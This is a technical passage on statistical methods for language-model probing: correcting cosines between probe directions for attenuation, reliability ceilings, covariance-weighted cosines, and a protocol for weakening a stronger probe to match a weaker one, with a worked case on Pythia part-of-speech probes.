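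The formula was also accurate for the harmful and harmless prompts on which Varshney measured separations of 33 to 61. With 256 prompts per class in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose activations have 1,536 entries, it predicted split-half cosines of 0.978 to 0.994 at six layers. The measured values were within 0.001 of these predictions.

At these separations, correcting for attenuation would change a cosine by about 1% at most. With the same number of prompts, a concept in the same model would have a direction as unreliable as task B's if its separation were about 2.2. Harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart, and these came from two different datasets, so differences in style may have increased the separation. Attenuation matters much more for subtle concepts and small samples. With 11 examples per class, even a separation of 33 would give a reliability of only 0.80.

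Even a small amount of noise matters when interpreting cosines very close to 1. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, may change the directions that probes and steering methods use. A model's refusal direction is the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Chhabra and Khalili reported a cosine of 0.996 between Llama-2-7B's refusal directions before and after quantization, but they did not report how many prompts they used to calculate it.

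Varshney estimated the split-half cosine to expect in Llama-2-7B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, once assuming the same total separation as in the Qwen model and once assuming the same separation per dimension.

| Prompts per class | Same total separation | Same separation per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.984 |
| 512 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| 1,024 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Depending on the number of prompts, 0.996 could be above or below the agreement between two halves of the data from an unchanged model, so it can't show by itself whether quantization changed the direction. The table also understates the agreement between directions fitted on all the prompts, which would be 0.996 and 0.998 for 512 prompts per class. Either way, the two published directions are only about 5° apart.

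Varshney ran the comparison directly on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 89 prompts per class. A researcher needs to measure split-half reliability separately for each quantized model, because quantization can make activations noisier as well as change the probe direction.

| Version | Cosine with the original direction | Split-half cosine within that version |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.9999 | 0.9827 |
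| 4-bit | 0.9647 | 0.9803 |

Varshney counted a direction as changed if its cosine with the original was more than two standard deviations below the version's own split-half cosine. The 4-bit version's direction was about 15° from the original, which put its cosine below the threshold of 0.9699, so it counted as changed. Varshney detected no change in the 8-bit version, but the rule would have missed any drop of less than about 0.01 below the split-half cosine.

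The 8-bit cosine is well above its split-half value because the original and quantized directions came from the same prompts and so shared most of their sampling error. This makes the rule conservative, because the cosine should exceed the split-half value if the direction hasn't changed. The 4-bit result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the direction changed in this model, although the quantization was simulated and applied only to the weights.

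### Reliability ceilings

Some researchers report the geometric mean of two reliabilities as a ceiling, the highest agreement to expect if the two underlying quantities were identical. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) used ceilings to compare 14 small language models. For each model, Vicidomini fitted a direction separating true from false statements for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as people's mother tongues or products' manufacturers. Vicidomini then asked whether the table of cosines between these directions was similar across models.

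Vicidomini built each model's table four times, each time from a different random sample of 60 statement pairs per kind of fact, and used the average correlation between the four versions as the table's reliability. The samples were full-size, so the Spearman–Brown formula wasn't needed. If one model's table has a reliability of 0.80 and another's 0.90, the ceiling on their agreement is √(0.80 × 0.90) = 0.85. When divided by these ceilings, the agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.49 to 0.98.

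These figures exclude kinds of fact for which a model's direction had an AUROC of 0.6 or less. For OLMo-2-1B, this left only 13 of the 33 kinds and raised the reliability from 0.59 to 0.91. Removing directions that are mostly noise makes the ceiling more useful, but it limits the claim to facts that the models represent well enough to measure.

The correction also helps when comparing models. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had the lowest reliability, 0.76, and the lowest average agreement with other models. Its corrected agreement was still the lowest, at 0.67, so random error in its table is unlikely to fully explain the low agreement. Vicidomini also found that using the same statements for both models in one pair raised their measured agreement by 0.035, so the main results compare tables from different samples.

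Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, applied a ceiling directly to the cosine between two probe directions. They asked language models to classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes, and told the models how costly a missed case was compared with a false alarm. One direction was the change in mean activation when the cost of a missed case rose from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm. The other was the change when the cost of a false alarm rose by the same amount.

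A model that used the costs properly should respond to these changes in opposite ways. If it responded only to the larger number, the two directions would be the same. To measure how closely two estimates of the same direction would match with this much data, Liu and colleagues split the patients into halves and compared each direction's estimates from the two halves. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the two directions was close to this ceiling for the first 30 layers, then fell to around 0.8.

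The early layers therefore show no evidence that the model distinguishes the two kinds of cost increase. In the later layers, the gap below the ceiling suggests a real difference, although at a cosine of 0.8 the directions are still much more similar than they would be if the model used the costs properly. A ceiling from half-size samples is slightly too low, so a gap below it is stronger evidence of a difference. But the two directions also came from the same patients, and shared error could have raised the cosine between them.

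### The covariance-weighted cosine

The covariance-weighted cosine, which tracked AUROC in the study by Ying and colleagues, also reduces noise, because it gives little weight to the parts of a direction that hardly affect the probe's answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* defines it with the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in the test data. For probe directions w₁ and w₂,

weighted cosine = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)).

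This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If all dimensions have the same variance and are uncorrelated, it equals the plain cosine.

Suppose two probes both give a weight of 1 to a dimension with a variance of 1. Each also has noisy weights with a total length of 3, spread over hundreds of dimensions that each have a variance of 0.01. If the noise is independent between the probes, the plain cosine is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, while the variance-weighted cosine is about 1/(1 + 9 × 0.01) = 0.92. The noisy weights make the directions look almost unrelated by the plain cosine, even though the probes produce nearly the same outputs.

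*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B and tested each one on the others. The weighted cosine between a probe and the probe trained on the test dataset explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, while the plain cosine explained 56%. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, yet a probe for statements true by definition had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

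The weighted cosine also predicted AUROC better than the plain cosine did in simulations of five kinds of data, including some with extreme values and skew. Its R² was at least 0.957 in each case, and the plain cosine's was at most 0.553.

The high R² is partly expected, because each dataset's own probe separated its classes almost perfectly, so another probe with closely correlated scores had to do well too. The result shows that the weighted cosine predicts transfer well. It doesn't prove that the low plain cosines came from noise, since the model could also have real but small differences in the low-variance dimensions. Split-half cosines would help settle this. If two probes trained on different halves of the same dataset also had a plain cosine near zero, noise would be enough to explain the low values between datasets.

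The right cosine depends on how the researcher plans to use the directions. The weighted cosine suits questions about whether a probe for one task will work on another. The plain cosine and its reliability are more relevant to steering and direction removal, because these act along the whole fitted vector, including its noisy low-variance part.

Reliability still needs to be measured after weighting, because high-variance dimensions contain estimation error too. In the running example, the spread within each class is the same in every direction, so weighting by the within-class covariance would change nothing. Each dataset also has its own covariance matrix, so a researcher comparing several pairs of tasks should use the same matrix for all of them. Otherwise, differences between the pairs may come from the weights.

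### Where the correction fails

A true cosine cannot exceed 1, so a corrected cosine above 1 shows that chance or a broken assumption has affected the result. Shared examples are a common cause. In the earlier example, tasks A and B used the same 200 negative sentences, and a true cosine of 0.6 appeared as 0.51. Dividing by 0.42 gives a corrected cosine of 1.22. If the true directions were at right angles, the same overlap would give a corrected cosine of 0.62, which would not look suspicious.

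*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives an exact formula for the correlation between two noisy measurements of the same structure. The formula includes terms for how the errors vary with each other and with the signal. The usual correction sets these terms to zero, so it is valid only when the errors are independent.

Said and colleagues found a likely case of this when they translated Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared the sentiment directions from the original and back-translated versions. In all fifteen comparisons, the cosine was higher than the geometric mean of the two reliabilities, so every corrected value would have been above 1. The two versions had the same content, so they shared much of their error.

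The correction is unstable when reliability is low, because a small change in the divisor has a large effect. In a hypothetical third task with a separation of 1 and the same 200 examples per class, the true reliability is 0.09, but chance would typically move the estimate to anywhere between 0.05 and 0.13. If the true cosine with an exact reference is 0.6, the researcher would measure 0.18, and the corrected value would be 0.81 with the lower estimate and 0.50 with the higher one. In about one dataset in fifty, the estimated reliability would be negative, making the correction impossible. Collecting more data, or matching the tasks on reliability, is safer than dividing by such a small number.

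A probe can also be reliable without having found the right concept. In one analysis of Yoruba, Said and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a message instead of using the last one. At layer 2 of AfroLlama, the sentiment direction had a high split-half cosine of 0.94. But its cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997 in absolute value, so the probe was consistently measuring length.

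A shortcut can make a weak probe look more reliable. The genre shortcut from the earlier example would raise task B's reliability from 0.29 to 0.44. The corrected cosine between the two tasks would still be wrong, at 0.32, because the correction removes only random error.

Said and colleagues guarded against the length shortcut by excluding any layer where the sentiment direction had a cosine of 0.15 or more with the length direction. Attenuation lowers these cosines too, so a probe can pass the check because it is noisy. For the least reliable Yoruba direction, a measured cosine of 0.15 would correspond to a true cosine of about 0.35, even if the length direction were exact. Researchers should therefore correct these cosines as well.

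## How to run a probe degradation ablation

Suppose a researcher has equalised the two probing setups and improved the sarcasm probe as far as the data allow, but the tense probe is still better. They can weaken the tense probe until it is no better than the sarcasm probe, then repeat the analysis. If probe quality alone produced the difference between the tasks, the difference should disappear. They have to redo everything that depends on the fitted probe, including the choice of layer, the cosines and any steering or removal runs.

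"Probe degradation ablation" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Searches using other terms, such as accuracy-matched, subsampled and noised probes, found no interpretability study that weakens one task's probe to the level of another's and then repeats the comparison. The procedure here combines parts that researchers have used separately.

Interpretability papers more often check each task's probe separately. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* refitted its probes on 5,000 examples instead of 2,000, and accuracy changed by less than three percentage points. That suggests the probes had enough data, but the accuracies for its two-class tasks still differed, at 80.1% and 87.5%.

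The removal experiments by Aamir and Bin Adil are a good candidate for this test because removal had an effect only in Qwen2.5-7B, whose direction scored highest of the three. But each direction came from a different model, so the model changed along with the probe. To change only the probe, one could refit the Qwen2.5-7B direction on fewer questions until its AUROC fell to 0.71, the score of the Llama-3.1-8B direction, and then remove it from Qwen2.5-7B.

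Neuroscientists come closer to the full procedure, because they often record different numbers of neurons or trials in the conditions they compare. *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics*, a study of mice, compared decoders for a prefrontal area and a sensory area. For each prefrontal recording, it drew 500 random sets of 81 neurons, the smallest number in any sensory recording. It then used the matched sets to test whether a decoder trained in one condition worked in another. *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation* compared decoding across tasks at seven population sizes, from 5 to 200 neurons, with 20 to 40 random draws at each size.

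Matching trial counts can explain unexpectedly low accuracy. *The Neural Representation of a Repeated Standard Stimulus in Dyslexia* trained classifiers to tell the first presentation of a stimulus from later ones, and accuracy was low for the fifth and sixth presentations. The sixth had only about a third as many trials as the second. Cutting the other repeats to the same number of trials substantially lowered their accuracy too.

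All three studies matched the amount of data but not the quality of the decoder. Tasks A and B in the running example have the same number of examples and the same dimensions, but their probes differ in quality.

### Ways to weaken a probe

| Method | Error it imitates | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer training examples | Estimation error from a small dataset | Class separation and label accuracy |
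| Flipped training labels | Random annotation mistakes | Class separation and number of examples |
| Noise added to the probe direction | Estimation error of a chosen size | The activations, the labels and the original fit |
| Noise added to activations | Overlapping classes | Number of examples and label accuracy |
| Fewer input dimensions | Activations that carry less of the information | The signal-to-error ratio in the remaining entries |
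| Early stopping | None reliably, since it can improve a probe | The activations and the labels |

#### Fewer training examples

Shrinking the training set is usually the best first choice, because you still fit the weakened probe the same way as the original. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, used 20 training sizes, each about 1.4 times the last, and tested every probe on a standard test set. These test sets had at least 100 examples each and 1,945 on average.

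However, their tuning procedure changed with the training size. With more than 128 examples, they chose each probe's settings on a fifth of the data. With 13 to 128 they used six-fold cross-validation, with 4 to 12 they held out two examples at a time, and with 2 or 3 they used the training examples themselves. This is reasonable for comparing probing methods, but in a degradation ablation a smaller sample may also change the penalty, and so the kind of direction the probe estimates. A difference-of-means probe avoids this because it has no penalty to tune. Fixing a logistic probe's penalty setting works less well, because many implementations sum the loss over examples, so the same penalty has more effect with fewer examples.

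The researcher should cut both classes equally. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) found that keeping 1,750 negatives, instead of balancing the classes, raised the AUROC of the five best probes for spam by an average of 0.045 when there were 1 to 10 positives, but made no difference when there were 50 to 150. In the running example, cutting both classes of task A from 200 to 50 lowers the cosine with the true direction from 0.78 to 0.53, while cutting only the positives lowers it to 0.62.

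Randomly cutting a dataset also preserves the variety of the original data. If the sarcasm dataset is small because it comes from only three forums, a random 50 sentences from a tense dataset with a hundred sources will not match it well. Sampling a few whole sources would match it more closely.

How much a cut weakens the direction depends on the type of probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted 150 probes five times each, leaving out a different fifth of the data every time. For each probe, it took the cosine between the two least similar versions. The median was 0.82 to 0.84 for the probe weights but 0.99 for the difference of class means. These cosines all overstate reliability because any two versions shared three quarters of their training examples, but the weights were clearly less stable. The researcher should therefore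 measure the reliability of whichever direction the analysis uses.

#### Flipped training labels

Kantamneni and colleagues also provide a template for adding label noise. They flipped training labels at 11 evenly spaced rates up to 0.5 and left the test labels correct. In the two-Gaussian model, a flip rate of e multiplies the signal's length by 1 − 2e and leaves the error's length about the same. Flipping the same number of labels in each class keeps the classes balanced and the threshold near the middle.

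The validation labels are harder to handle. Kantamneni and colleagues normally picked the best probing method on validation data, but they skipped this step in their label noise experiments because the validation labels were wrong too. Randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the average accuracy gap between any two settings by 1 − 2e. At a flip rate of 39%, a real gap of 10 points appears as about 2, so the researcher could easily pick a poor penalty by chance.

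Flipping labels does little to a direction that has very little estimation error. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors for six behaviours, including power-seeking, from 800 pairs of responses each. When they swapped the labels in more than about 20% of the pairs, steering became much weaker for most behaviours. The vector got shorter, but its direction barely changed, and they note that a method that tunes the length would be almost immune to the flips.

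The Gaussian model gives the same result for well-separated classes. If a task had ten times task A's separation, flipping a quarter of its labels would lower the probe's cosine with the true direction only from 0.997 to 0.988. To weaken such a probe, a researcher would have to flip nearly half the labels or cut the data as well.

To imitate annotators who all make the same mistake, such as missing deadpan sarcasm, the researcher needs to corrupt the data systematically rather than with random flips. Anderson and colleagues did this by replacing some training pairs with pairs for a different behaviour, which turned the vector towards that behaviour.

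#### Noise added to the probe direction

The researcher can leave the fit alone and add a random vector to the finished direction. This takes almost no computation and sets the reliability precisely. If the noise is independent of the direction and x times as long, it divides the reliability by 1 + x². To bring probe A down to probe B's reliability, the researcher therefore needs

x = √(reliability of A / reliability of B − 1) = √(0.62 / 0.29 − 1) ≈ 1.07.

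The noise vector is slightly longer than the direction itself and turns it by about 47°.

Anderson and colleagues used a related method to rotate steering vectors by chosen angles. They added false training examples, which made up 30% of the data, far out along a random direction. Steering weakened as the angle grew, but the results varied widely across three trials, so an ablation needs more than a few random directions.

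The shape of the noise matters as well as its length, because sampling error in a difference of means is larger in directions where the activations vary more. Noise of equal size in every entry puts too much error in dimensions that hardly vary, which lowers the plain cosine while barely affecting F1. Researchers can get the right shape by splitting one class at random into two equal halves and subtracting one half's mean from the other's. This cancels out the concept and leaves only sampling error, which they can scale to the required length. The method works for difference-of-means probes but not for logistic weights, whose errors have a different shape.

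Adding noise to the probe direction also changes where the threshold should be. Language-model activations usually have a large common mean, so even a small change in direction can put every example on the same side of the old threshold. The researcher should reset the threshold to the midpoint between the classes along the new direction, or use AUROC.

#### Noise added to activations

Adding random noise to the saved activations spreads out both classes, which reduces the separation between them. If the noise in each entry has standard deviation s, in units of the spread within a class, the separation falls from r to r/√(1 + s²). For task A, s = 1.73 reduces the separation from 4 to 2, the same as task B's.

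The entries of real activation vectors differ greatly in their spread, so equal noise would overwhelm some and barely affect others. *Widespread, perception-related information in the human brain scales with levels of consciousness* weakened decoders of brain activity and handled a similar problem by scaling the noise in each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue) to the strength of that voxel's signal. It increased the noise in six steps from zero. For activations, adding noise with the same covariance as the data within a class reduces the separation between classes by the same factor in every direction.

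The noise should go into copies of the activations, not into the running model, where it could change the behaviour that the researcher wants to measure. The effect on behaviour can be small. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) added noise inside DiffuCoder, a model that writes code, and the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable, even though the noise lowered the AUROC of a probe for whether the code would be correct.

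#### Fewer input dimensions

The brain study also trained decoders on random samples of 100 to 10,735 voxels. The equivalent for a probe is to train it on a random subset of the entries in each activation. In the running example, training probe A on only 116 of the 1,000 entries lowers its F1 to 0.70.

Dropping dimensions imitates a layer or token position that carries only part of the information, rather than a badly estimated direction. The signal and the error lose the same share of their squared lengths, so the fitted direction is as accurate as before within the remaining entries. If both halves of a split-half test use the same 116 entries, the reliability stays at 0.62. But the direction's cosine with the full true direction falls from 0.78 to 0.27 when the missing entries are set to zero. Split-half reliability does not detect this loss, so dropping dimensions is a poor way to match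 probes on reliability.

#### Early stopping

Stopping training early is an unreliable way to degrade a probe because it often makes the probe better. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied logistic regression with more dimensions than examples. They proved that early stopping can reach near-optimal accuracy with polynomially many examples in cases where any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many, and showed that it works much like a ridge penalty.

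In the running example, stopping after one step gives the best direction. The weights start at zero, so the probe initially gives every example a probability of 0.5. With balanced classes, the first step moves the weights exactly along the difference-of-means direction, which is the best a ridge-penalised probe could reach on this data.

Unfinished training can also ruin a probe's score without damaging its direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* trained regression probes to predict how common each token is, on a scale where the average was −6.93. The training was too short for the constant term to move that far. In Pythia-410M, the probe's R², the share of variance it explained, was −2.99, but its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the correct values. Subtracting the average from the targets before training raised R² to 0.83 but the correlation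 only to 0.93.

Switching to a simpler type of probe is also unsuitable, because it can change the direction under study as well as the probe's quality. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) fitted three types of linear probe to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would obey the system prompt or the user when the two conflicted. Their best balanced accuracies were 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97. But the average absolute cosines between pairs of their directions, over all layers, were only 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30, so replacing the best probe with the worst would mean studying a different direction.

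### Matching on F1 or on reliability

The obvious target is the weaker probe's score. In the running example, probe B has an F1 of 0.70, so the researcher would cut task A's training set until probe A also scored 0.70. The table shows how probe A changes as its training set shrinks. The last column is probe A's measured cosine with the exact reference direction. The true cosine is 0.6 in both tasks.

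| Probe | Examples per class | F1 | Cosine with true direction | Reliability | Measured similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| A | 100 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| A | 50 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| A | 25 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| A | 10 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| B | 200 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Probe A matches probe B's F1 when it is trained on only about 10 examples per class, but its measured similarity is then 0.16, half of task B's 0.32. Task A now looks less similar to the reference than task B, whereas the original analysis made it look more similar. The true similarities are equal. With 50 examples per class, probe A is as reliable as probe B, and both measured similarities are 0.32. Probe A's F1 is still 0.86, so a researcher who looked only at F1 would think the matching was incomplete.

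Matching on F1 goes too far here because the classes in task A are further apart. A probe's F1 in this model depends on the product of the class separation r and the cosine c with the true direction. To bring this product down to task B's value without changing r, the researcher has to make c much smaller in task A than in task B. After matching on F1,

c for A / c for B = r for B / r for A = 2/4 = 0.5,

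and the measured similarities differ by the same factor. Matching on F1 therefore over-corrects whenever the weaker task has the smaller class separation and the method of weakening leaves the separations as they are. It can also reverse a real difference. If the true similarities were 0.6 for task A and 0.4 for task B, F1 matching would give 0.16 and 0.21.

Matching on F1 distorts direction-removal results in the same way. The F1-matched version of probe A would remove only 7% of the class difference in its task, while the reliability-matched version would remove 29%, the same as probe B.

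Most other ways of weakening probe A give the same pattern:

| Method applied to task A | To match reliability | F1 then | To match F1 | Similarity then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer examples per class | 50 | 0.86 | 10 | 0.16 |
| Training labels flipped | 25% | 0.86 | 39% | 0.16 |
| Noise on the direction, relative to its length | 1.1 | 0.86 | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| Noise on training activations only (s) | 1.7 | 0.86 | 4.5 | 0.16 |
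| Noise on training and test activations (s) | 1.7 | 0.70 | 1.7 | 0.32 |

The bottom row is an exception because noise in both sets of activations reduces task A's separation to 2, making the two tasks identical in every respect that affects the probe. Matching on F1 works when the method of weakening reproduces the cause of the weaker score. Suppose instead probe B scored 0.70 because it had only 10 examples per class, with a separation of 4. Cutting task A to 10 examples per class would then match both F1 and reliability. Adding noise to task A's activations would match F1 but leave its cosine with the truth at 0.53, against 0.27 for task B.

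Researchers rarely know why a real probe scores poorly, so reliability is the safer quantity to match when an outcome depends on the probe's direction. F1 is the better choice when the outcome depends on the probe's answers. In the earlier example of two authors whose true rates differ by 0.30, probe B would measure a difference of 0.12. Probe A would measure 0.21 if degraded to match B's reliability, and 0.12 if degraded to match B's F1. Strictly, both recall and the false-positive rate need to match, because probes with the same F1 can differ in these.

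Reliability is easy to measure on a reduced training set. The researcher draws two non-overlapping groups of 50 examples per class from task A's 200, fits a probe on each, and takes the cosine between the two directions. This cosine is the reliability at 50 examples and needs no Spearman–Brown adjustment. Averaging over many pairs makes it more precise. The target comes from the ordinary split-half estimate for task B, which is itself uncertain. If task B's true reliability is 0.29 but the estimate is 0.25, the researcher will cut task A to about 42 examples per class instead of 50, and task A's similarity will come out at 0.30 instead of 0.32.

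### The protocol

1. Write down the outcome, the target and the rule for deciding whether a difference remains.
2. Choose one main way of weakening the better probe, and a second way as a check.
3. Weaken the better probe in at least five steps, from full strength to beyond the target.
4. At each step, make about 100 random draws, and repeat the tuning and the choice of layer in each one.
5. Score every probe on the same test set, with clean labels.
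6. Measure the reliability at each step.
7. Scale all directions to the same length, then repeat the rest of the analysis with them and with random directions.
8. Plot the outcome against both F1 and reliability, and mark the weaker task on each plot.

Writing the plan first matters because five methods and two targets give ten versions of the result, and in the running example some of them reverse the others. Aamir and Bin Adil wrote down six hypotheses, the thresholds for each and the order of the experiments before they collected any data, and published a list of later deviations. They also found that fixing the random seed did not remove all variation between runs. Their code processed the questions in a different order each time, which moved a threshold by up to 0.02 until they sorted the questions.

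#### Steps and random draws

Each step should cut the probe's training set by the same factor rather than by the same number of examples, because small cuts may not weaken the probe. *Beyond Forgetting* fitted probes for truthfulness on 3% to 90% of a dataset and found that they converged quickly as the sample grew. In such a case, going from 90% to 70% would hardly weaken the probe, but halving the data repeatedly eventually would. Each smaller training set can be a subset of the larger one, as in the part-of-speech experiment in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, so that differences between steps depend less on which examples the researcher happened to draw.

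A single draw is too noisy. In task A with 50 examples per class, the similarity estimate from one draw would typically be off by about 0.027. Averaging 100 draws from the same 200 examples per class reduces this error to about 0.014. As with split-half estimates, further draws barely help, and the spread across draws is not a standard error. To get a confidence interval, the researcher can resample the original examples with replacement and repeat the whole procedure each time. The two non-overlapping groups then need to come from different original examples, because copies of the same sentence in both groups would inflate the reliability.

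The researcher should average the outcomes from the draws rather than the directions, because averaging directions from many small training sets cancels their errors and produces a probe close to the full-strength one.

#### Test labels and layers

Flipping test labels along with training labels makes the probes look matched when they are not. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, probe A has an F1 of 0.86 on clean test labels. If a quarter of the test labels were also wrong, its measured F1 would be 0.68. Probe A would then appear slightly worse than probe B, but the drop from 0.86 to 0.68 would come entirely from the wrong test labels. If task B's test labels contain mistakes, correcting a sample of them is better than adding mistakes to task A's.

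Repeating the layer selection matters because it is less consistent with a weak probe. Suppose a weakened probe has a true accuracy of 0.75 at one layer and 0.70 at another. With 100 validation sentences and independent errors, it would score higher at the worse layer about one time in five. Probe B's layer selection was subject to this kind of noise, so keeping the layer selected with the full-strength probe A would give task A an advantage. But changing layers can also change the outcome for reasons unrelated to reliability. Running the analysis again with task A's original layer shows how much of the change comes from the layer.

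Picking the best of many positions also inflates its score, especially for weak probes. Aamir and Bin Adil searched up to 1,920 attention-head positions (attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). They shuffled the labels 200 times, recorded the best AUROC over all positions each time, and required a head's AUROC on the real labels to beat the 95th percentile of those best scores. The same check would show whether a heavily weakened probe still detects anything at its chosen layer.

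#### Vector length and random directions

Weakening a probe changes the length of its vector, which matters for steering. In the running example, the difference-of-means vector for task A has a length of 5.1 with 200 examples per class, 7.5 with 50, and 14.7 with 10. The component along the true direction stays at about 4, so all of the added length is error. If the researcher adds the raw vector to the activations, the weakened probe will shift them as far along the true direction as the original probe did, but will also disturb them more in other directions.

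*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) observed this pattern when it used more examples. The raw differences between positive and negative activations became smaller, but steering improved. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets could be used at higher strengths. Unlike using fewer examples, flipping labels shortens the vector, to 3.7 for task A at a flip rate of 25%. Scaling every vector to the same length makes the methods comparable. Direction removal does not need this step, because projection does not depend on the vector's length.

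Random directions show what the analysis would find with no signal. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three kinds as steering controls. One had the same length as the real vector, one came from shuffled labels, and one disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors changed the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while all three controls stayed near zero. Shuffled labels suit a degradation ablation best because they produce sampling error of the same shape as the error in the weakened probe.

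A random-direction control can also show that an effect is specific to the probe direction even when it isn't the intended effect. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, DiffuCoder solved 43.3% of its tasks without steering and averaged 42.9% across ten random steering directions. Steering towards the probe's "correct" side lowered the solve rate to 38.8%, and steering towards the "incorrect" side lowered it to 29.8%. The probe direction clearly had a larger effect than a random one, but even steering towards "correct" didn't help.

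For cosines, the random control shows when a probe has been weakened too much. In 1,000 dimensions, random directions have cosines of about ±0.03 with the reference. Probe A's similarity of 0.16 at 10 examples per class is still five times that. But if task A's true similarity were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the measured value at 50 examples would be about 0.05, which a single draw could not distinguish from chance.

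#### Plotting the result

In the running example, task A's curve on the plot against F1 falls from 0.47 to 0.16 and passes well below task B's point. On the plot against reliability, it passes through task B's point. The second plot is easier to read with the square root of reliability on the horizontal axis. With an exact reference, the measured cosine is the true cosine times this square root, so task A's points should fall on a straight line through the origin with a slope of 0.6. For direction removal, the share of the class difference removed is proportional to reliability, so no square root is needed.

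We can also use the line to check the methods used to weaken the probe. If training on fewer examples and flipping labels give points on the same line, both are probably adding only random error. If the points from one method fall off the line, that method may be changing something else, such as which layer is selected or which direction a penalised probe estimates.

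## A worked case: weakening part-of-speech probes in Pythia

In the running example, a weaker probe always gives a smaller similarity, but a real measure can rise as the probe gets weaker. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues cut the training data for part-of-speech probes to a quarter, a sixteenth and a sixty-fourth, and one of their measures rose to about three times its original value. A second measure, which subtracts the result for a control probe trained on the same small samples, stayed about the same.

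They used two models from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite of language models with copies, called checkpoints, saved throughout training. They wanted to know when during training a model's loss becomes sensitive to a concept, and whether this happens before a probe can detect the concept well.

### Optimization Engagement and Concept Energy

A language model's loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. The gradient of the loss at an activation is a vector that gives, for each entry of the activation, the rate at which the loss changes as that entry changes. Wang and colleagues averaged the squared length of this gradient over many tokens and calculated the share of this average that falls in the subspace a probe reads.

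Their part-of-speech probe has one weight vector for each of 16 tags and picks the tag with the highest result. Only the differences between the 16 vectors affect the choice, and these span 15 directions. In Pythia-410M, whose activations have 1,024 entries, a random subspace of 15 directions captures 15/1,024 of the squared gradient on average, or about 1.5%. For m directions in d dimensions, the first measure is

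Optimization Engagement = log₂(share of the gradient / (m/d)).

A share of 1.5% gives a part-of-speech probe a value of 0, 3% gives about 1, and 0.75% gives about −1.

The second measure, Concept Energy, is the real probe's Optimization Engagement minus that of a control probe, which learns random tags assigned to words, following Hewitt and Liang. Because both probes have the same number of directions, Concept Energy also equals the log₂ of the ratio of the real probe's share of the gradient to the control probe's. From step 64 of training on, its median for parts of speech in Pythia-410M was 0.38, so the real probe's subspace typically captured about 1.3 times as much of the gradient as the control probe's.

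Subtracting the control probes' values affects the results even with full training data. For named entities and three other tasks, the control probes also had positive Optimization Engagement, so the real probes' values alone would overstate how much the loss relates to the concept. For two tasks about sentence structure, the real probes' values were near zero or negative, and Concept Energy was positive only because the control probes' values were even lower. Wang and colleagues also warn that Concept Energy describes the geometry of the gradient and is not evidence that the model uses a concept.

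### Why twelve tasks need a check on probe quality

The main study covers 12 tasks and 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000, with new probes at every layer and checkpoint. For each task, Wang and colleagues compared the timing of the first clear peak in Concept Energy with that of the steepest rise in selectivity. In Pythia-410M, the peak came first in 11 tasks, and the two coincided for parts of speech. In Pythia-1B, the peak came first in nine tasks, coincided with the rise in two, and came later for parts of speech.

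All the probes had the same optimiser settings, but they differed greatly in quality. The table shows the five tasks in which a probe predicts a statistic of the text, such as how common a token is. PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much an earlier token changes the probability of the current one. The probe scores are for the best layer at the last checkpoint, and the Concept Energy values are medians over layers and checkpoints from step 64 onward.

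| Target, Pythia-410M | Training examples | Probe R² | Concept Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of a token | 37,287 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| Log-probability given the previous token | 16,685 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Log-probability given the previous two tokens | 108,566 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| PMI with the previous token | 16,685 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| PMI with the token before that | 108,566 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

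Worse probes have lower Concept Energy, with one small exception. The loss may really be most sensitive to how common a token is and least sensitive to patterns across three tokens. But the weaker probes may also have found worse directions. The number of directions cannot explain the pattern, because each of these probes has only one.

### Training the probes on less data

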